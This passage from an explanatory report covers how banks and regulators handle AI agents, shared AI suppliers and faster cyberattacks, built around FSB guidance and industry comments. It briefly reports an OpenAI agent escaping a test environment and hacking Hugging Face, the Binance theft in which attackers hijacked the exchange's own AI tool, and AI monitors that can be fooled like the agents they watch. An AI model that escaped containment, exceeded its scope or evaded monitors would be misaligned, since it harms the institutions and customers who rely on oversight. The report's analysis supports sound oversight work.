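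People can't watch every action as the number of agents grows. In its draft, the FSB therefore expected AI systems to do more of the monitoring and to alert people when an agent drifts outside its limits, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The institution and its staff would remain accountable. AI monitoring seems unavoidable for a bank with thousands of agents, but a monitor built on the same model as the agent may be fooled by the same trick. The bank would be safer if ordinary software also enforced a few fixed limits, such as a maximum refund per day.

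Organizations also disagree about what to record. For some uses, the FSB's draft recommended logging a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. AIUC objects that this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and would instead record the agent's inputs, tools used, permissions, any human approvals, and what happened. The CRI wants less emphasis on explaining exactly how complex models work and more on testing, monitoring and limits.

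AIUC has the better argument on records, because an investigator can check whether a refund took place but not whether a model's stated reason was its real one. The CRI's position is realistic about the technology, though it would also be convenient for the CRI's members, who would have less to explain. That position works better for an internal drafting tool than for a loan decision, where the law may require specific reasons.

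### When an agent exceeds its scope

The CRI also asked who is responsible when an agent acts outside its intended scope. In July, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune.

The FSB's draft had recommended that institutions treat AI as "synthetic employees". The comparison is useful for setting access rights, because a bank can give an agent its own account, limited permissions and a supervisor. It is less useful for deciding who is responsible. An employee who breaks the rules can lose a job or face a lawsuit, and usually wants to avoid both. An agent can't bear those consequences, so the bank has to assign responsibility to people and companies.

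The FSB removed the recommendation in October. According to The Express Tribune, the FSB now advises firms to recognize that agents "do not reason like humans" and may pursue the goals they are given in unexpected ways. The FSB attributed its stronger recommendations on agents partly to feedback on the draft, so the CRI's comment may have contributed, although it raised the question of responsibility without proposing an answer.

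A bank first needs to know who or what acted. JPMorgan Chase suggested that firms should be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software, for example by giving each agent an identifier. In the case of the ten refunds, the bank could tell from good records whether it had never set a limit per customer or the supplier had removed one in an update. If the supplier had removed the limit, the bank might recover the $350 from it, depending on the contract, but this would be very unlikely if the bank had never set one.

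### When agents of different firms meet

The CRI warned that if each institution supervises only its own AI agents, it may miss some of the risks that arise when agents from different institutions interact. The CRI gave no example, so the one below is hypothetical.

Suppose a builder's bank uses an agent to pay invoices, and a timber supplier's bank uses another to stop fraud. The first agent sends $50,000, which the second bank's system rejects because of a temporary limit. The first agent then splits the sum into ten payments of $5,000. Splitting payments is a common pattern in fraud, so the second agent freezes the supplier's account, and the supplier can't pay its workers on Friday.

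Both agents did what their banks had approved, and both banks could have complete records for every objective. Neither bank would have found the problem by testing only its own agent. They could test their agents together, but a bank that exchanges payments with thousands of others can't do this with all of them. Identifiers like those JPMorgan Chase proposed could help if they traveled with the payment, because the second bank would then know that software had split it.

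### Why all banks can depend on the same few models

The Framework's known objectives on suppliers cover how an institution chooses its own suppliers, agrees on service levels, documents risks and checks that suppliers keep to their contracts. A bank can do all of this well without learning how many other banks depend on the same supplier.

Suppose 100 banks each use an AI system that fails on one day in 1,000. In one case they have 100 unrelated suppliers, and in the other they share one:

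| | 100 unrelated suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank's system fails today | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average number of banks with a failure per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least five banks have a failure on the same day | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Banks affected when a supplier fails | 1 | 100 |

Each bank's own records would look the same in both cases. Each bank has an equally reliable supplier and an equally good contract, and can meet the same 230 objectives. But if a supplier fails, customers can switch to another bank's services only in the first case, because in the second every bank has the same problem at once.

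Careful selection could even make the concentration worse. If every bank applies similar criteria under GV-6.1.1, many will choose the supplier with the best security and the most complete documentation. Each bank's choice would be sensible, but together the banks would become more dependent on one company.

Adding a second supplier may help less than it seems, because both suppliers could depend on the same company. Two chatbot companies could rent the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products, or run on the same cloud service. The FSB points out that the providers of cloud services, hardware and foundation models are often highly concentrated, and that some companies supply several of these. If a supplier replaces its model without notice, two systems that used different models could suddenly depend on the same one.

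A shared model can also cause trouble without breaking down. If ten lenders rent the same credit model, all ten may wrongly reject the same applicant. In financial markets, firms that rely on similar models may sell the same assets at the same time. Prices then fall, and the models may respond by recommending more sales.

The CRI told the FSB that practices for individual institutions, "while necessary, may not fully address risks of this nature on their own", and it wants regulators to oversee concentration across the whole system. This is a significant admission because the CRI published the Framework, which is also for individual institutions. Supplier checks are still useful, because a bank with a bad supplier will have trouble whatever other banks do.

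### An AI bill of materials and other proposals

The CRI's most concrete proposal is an AI bill of materials, a list of the components, data sources and other systems that an AI system depends on. Security teams already use similar lists for ordinary software.

Suppose a bank has 30 AI systems and someone discovers malicious code in a free software library. If the bank had lists of the software each system uses, it could search for the library's name, find that four systems use it, and switch those off the same afternoon, instead of emailing its suppliers and waiting for their answers.

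The lists can be only as accurate and complete as the information suppliers provide. A supplier may refuse to name the model it uses, or may not know what its own suppliers have changed. Small banks have little bargaining power to demand this information, so they would benefit most if large banks or regulators made the lists a normal part of contracts.

A bank's list also shows only that bank's dependencies. If a regulator combined the lists of 100 banks, it might find that 70 of them depend on one model. The CRI proposed the lists for institutions' own records, not for this purpose. A combined list would also be very useful to an attacker, though regulators could reduce that danger by collecting only the names of the main models and cloud providers.

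AIUC proposed measuring this problem by, among other things, how many institutions use the same model, how much money an agent can move and how quickly, and how long a firm takes to detect and reverse an error. It also wants firms to classify incidents and near misses in the same way. If five banks each reported a few strange refunds after the same model update, a regulator could then recognize that they shared a problem.

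One precaution banks can take on their own is to make sure employees can still do the work. DIGIT reports that the FSB's final version also identifies the loss of employees' skills as a risk. The community bank could switch off its chatbot for one day each quarter to see whether its phone staff can handle the extra calls. If they can't, the bank will find out during a planned test rather than an unexpected outage.

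### Less time to repair software

When researchers find a flaw in software, its developers write a fix, or patch, for customers to install. Attackers can study the patch to work out what the flaw was, then attack customers who haven't installed it yet. This used to take a lot of skill and often weeks of work. The FSB notes that some advanced AI models can find and exploit flaws on their own, which leaves much less time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited.

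FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in his *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, describes this as a warning about cyber risks.

The number of known security flaws has risen sharply. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that there were more than 100,000 by mid-November, or over 300 a day, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, or roughly 1,400, so a bank gains more from quickly repairing the flaws attackers exploit than from working through all of them in order.

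Attackers can exploit a flaw within days of its patch. On 21 October, developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of widespread attacks.

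Many banks would struggle to react within five days if a committee has to approve each change. Suppose the committee meets every two weeks, and staff then need three days to test and install a patch. The patch could take up to 17 days, which is soon enough if attackers need a month to exploit the flaw. If they need five days, the bank patches in time only when the next meeting is at most two days away, which happens about one time in seven.

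The Cyber Risk Institute likewise told the FSB that manual repair cycles can no longer keep pace, and that risk managers have to make critical decisions faster than older committee structures were designed to support. This is awkward for the Framework, since more than a third of its objectives are about governance. Good governance doesn't have to be slow, but a bank that adds an approval step for each new objective could become less safe.

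The Framework also covers only part of the problem, because it is about the AI an institution uses. An attacker can use AI against a payment server that contains no AI. MG-4.1.6, on incidents, helps if the target is one of the bank's AI systems, but for other software the bank has to rely on its general security program, such as one based on the CRI Profile.

The best remedy is probably to make some decisions in advance. The board could allow the IT manager to install patches for critical flaws in internet-facing systems immediately and have the committee review them afterwards. The risk is that a patch may itself be faulty. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted banks around the world. The IT manager should try a patch on one server first and be able to undo it.

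President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity directs federal agencies, not banks, so a bank's own staff or suppliers still have to test and install its patches.

### The Binance theft

An attack that involves AI can still be slow. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the attackers prepared for months. They held sham job interviews and hijacked one of the exchange's own AI tools.

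How much AI mattered is less clear. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was the hijacking of the victim's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI.

This is a good reason not to treat the theft as proof that AI has made attackers unstoppable. But a single step, such as taking over an AI tool, can still be decisive. The attacker gains whatever access the tool has, and the tool's activity may look normal to the security team.

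The case is therefore better evidence for the risk of AI agents than for the risk of faster attacks. The attackers had months to prepare, so quicker patching might not have stopped them. Strict limits on what the AI tool could access might have done more, and a bank can set such limits only for tools in its inventory. The Framework's objectives under Govern 1.6 would help with the inventory, but listing the tool without restricting its access would have done little.

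### How the FSB's practices compare

The FSB and the Framework overlap on all three risks, but the FSB has more to say about agents:

| Risk | The Framework | FSB draft, June 2026 | FSB final version, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | General objectives on supervision, monitoring and incidents | AI as "synthetic employees", with more monitoring by AI as agents multiply | Clear triggers for human approval, more intensive oversight of riskier uses, and no "synthetic employees" |
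| Shared suppliers | Choosing and monitoring each supplier | Warnings about concentration and correlated behavior, with practices for individual firms | Further advice on third-party risks |
| Faster attacks | Response to AI incidents | Cyber exercises, information sharing and AI tools for defense | Testing, information sharing and security controls |

The triggers for approval are the most useful addition. The community bank could let its chatbot make one refund of up to $35 per customer each month and require an employee's approval for any other refund. That should leave few enough requests for the employee to read each one. The OCC's examiners look at similar aspects of autonomy and human oversight, so a national bank could use the same triggers to prepare for an examination.

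An agent can still be useful when people must approve its proposals. The FSB's draft describes a large bank whose agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud team must approve every rule. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year, though other measures may account for some of that reduction.

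The FSB's practices are weaker on the speed of attacks. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the draft practices for risks from frontier models, although some of the practices would help. The main revisions DIGIT lists for the final version concern agents, documentation, transparency and third parties, so this gap probably remains.

The CRI had also asked the FSB to cite the Framework next to the NIST AI RMF in an appendix to the final report. Neither DIGIT nor The Express Tribune mentions such a citation, but a journalist could easily leave it out. A citation would bring the Framework to the attention of banks abroad without giving it legal force, because the FSB's own practices aren't binding.

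In October, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gave examples of good practice and areas for improvement, rather than general practices, in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples come from its supervision, its contact with firms and its AI Lab, which includes AI Live Testing, where firms try out AI in real markets with the regulator's support. Live testing fits the CRI's argument for monitoring AI in use, since an agent may behave differently with real customers than in a test. The FCA can also compare the firms it works with and notice when several depend on the same model, which a bank with only its own records can't do.
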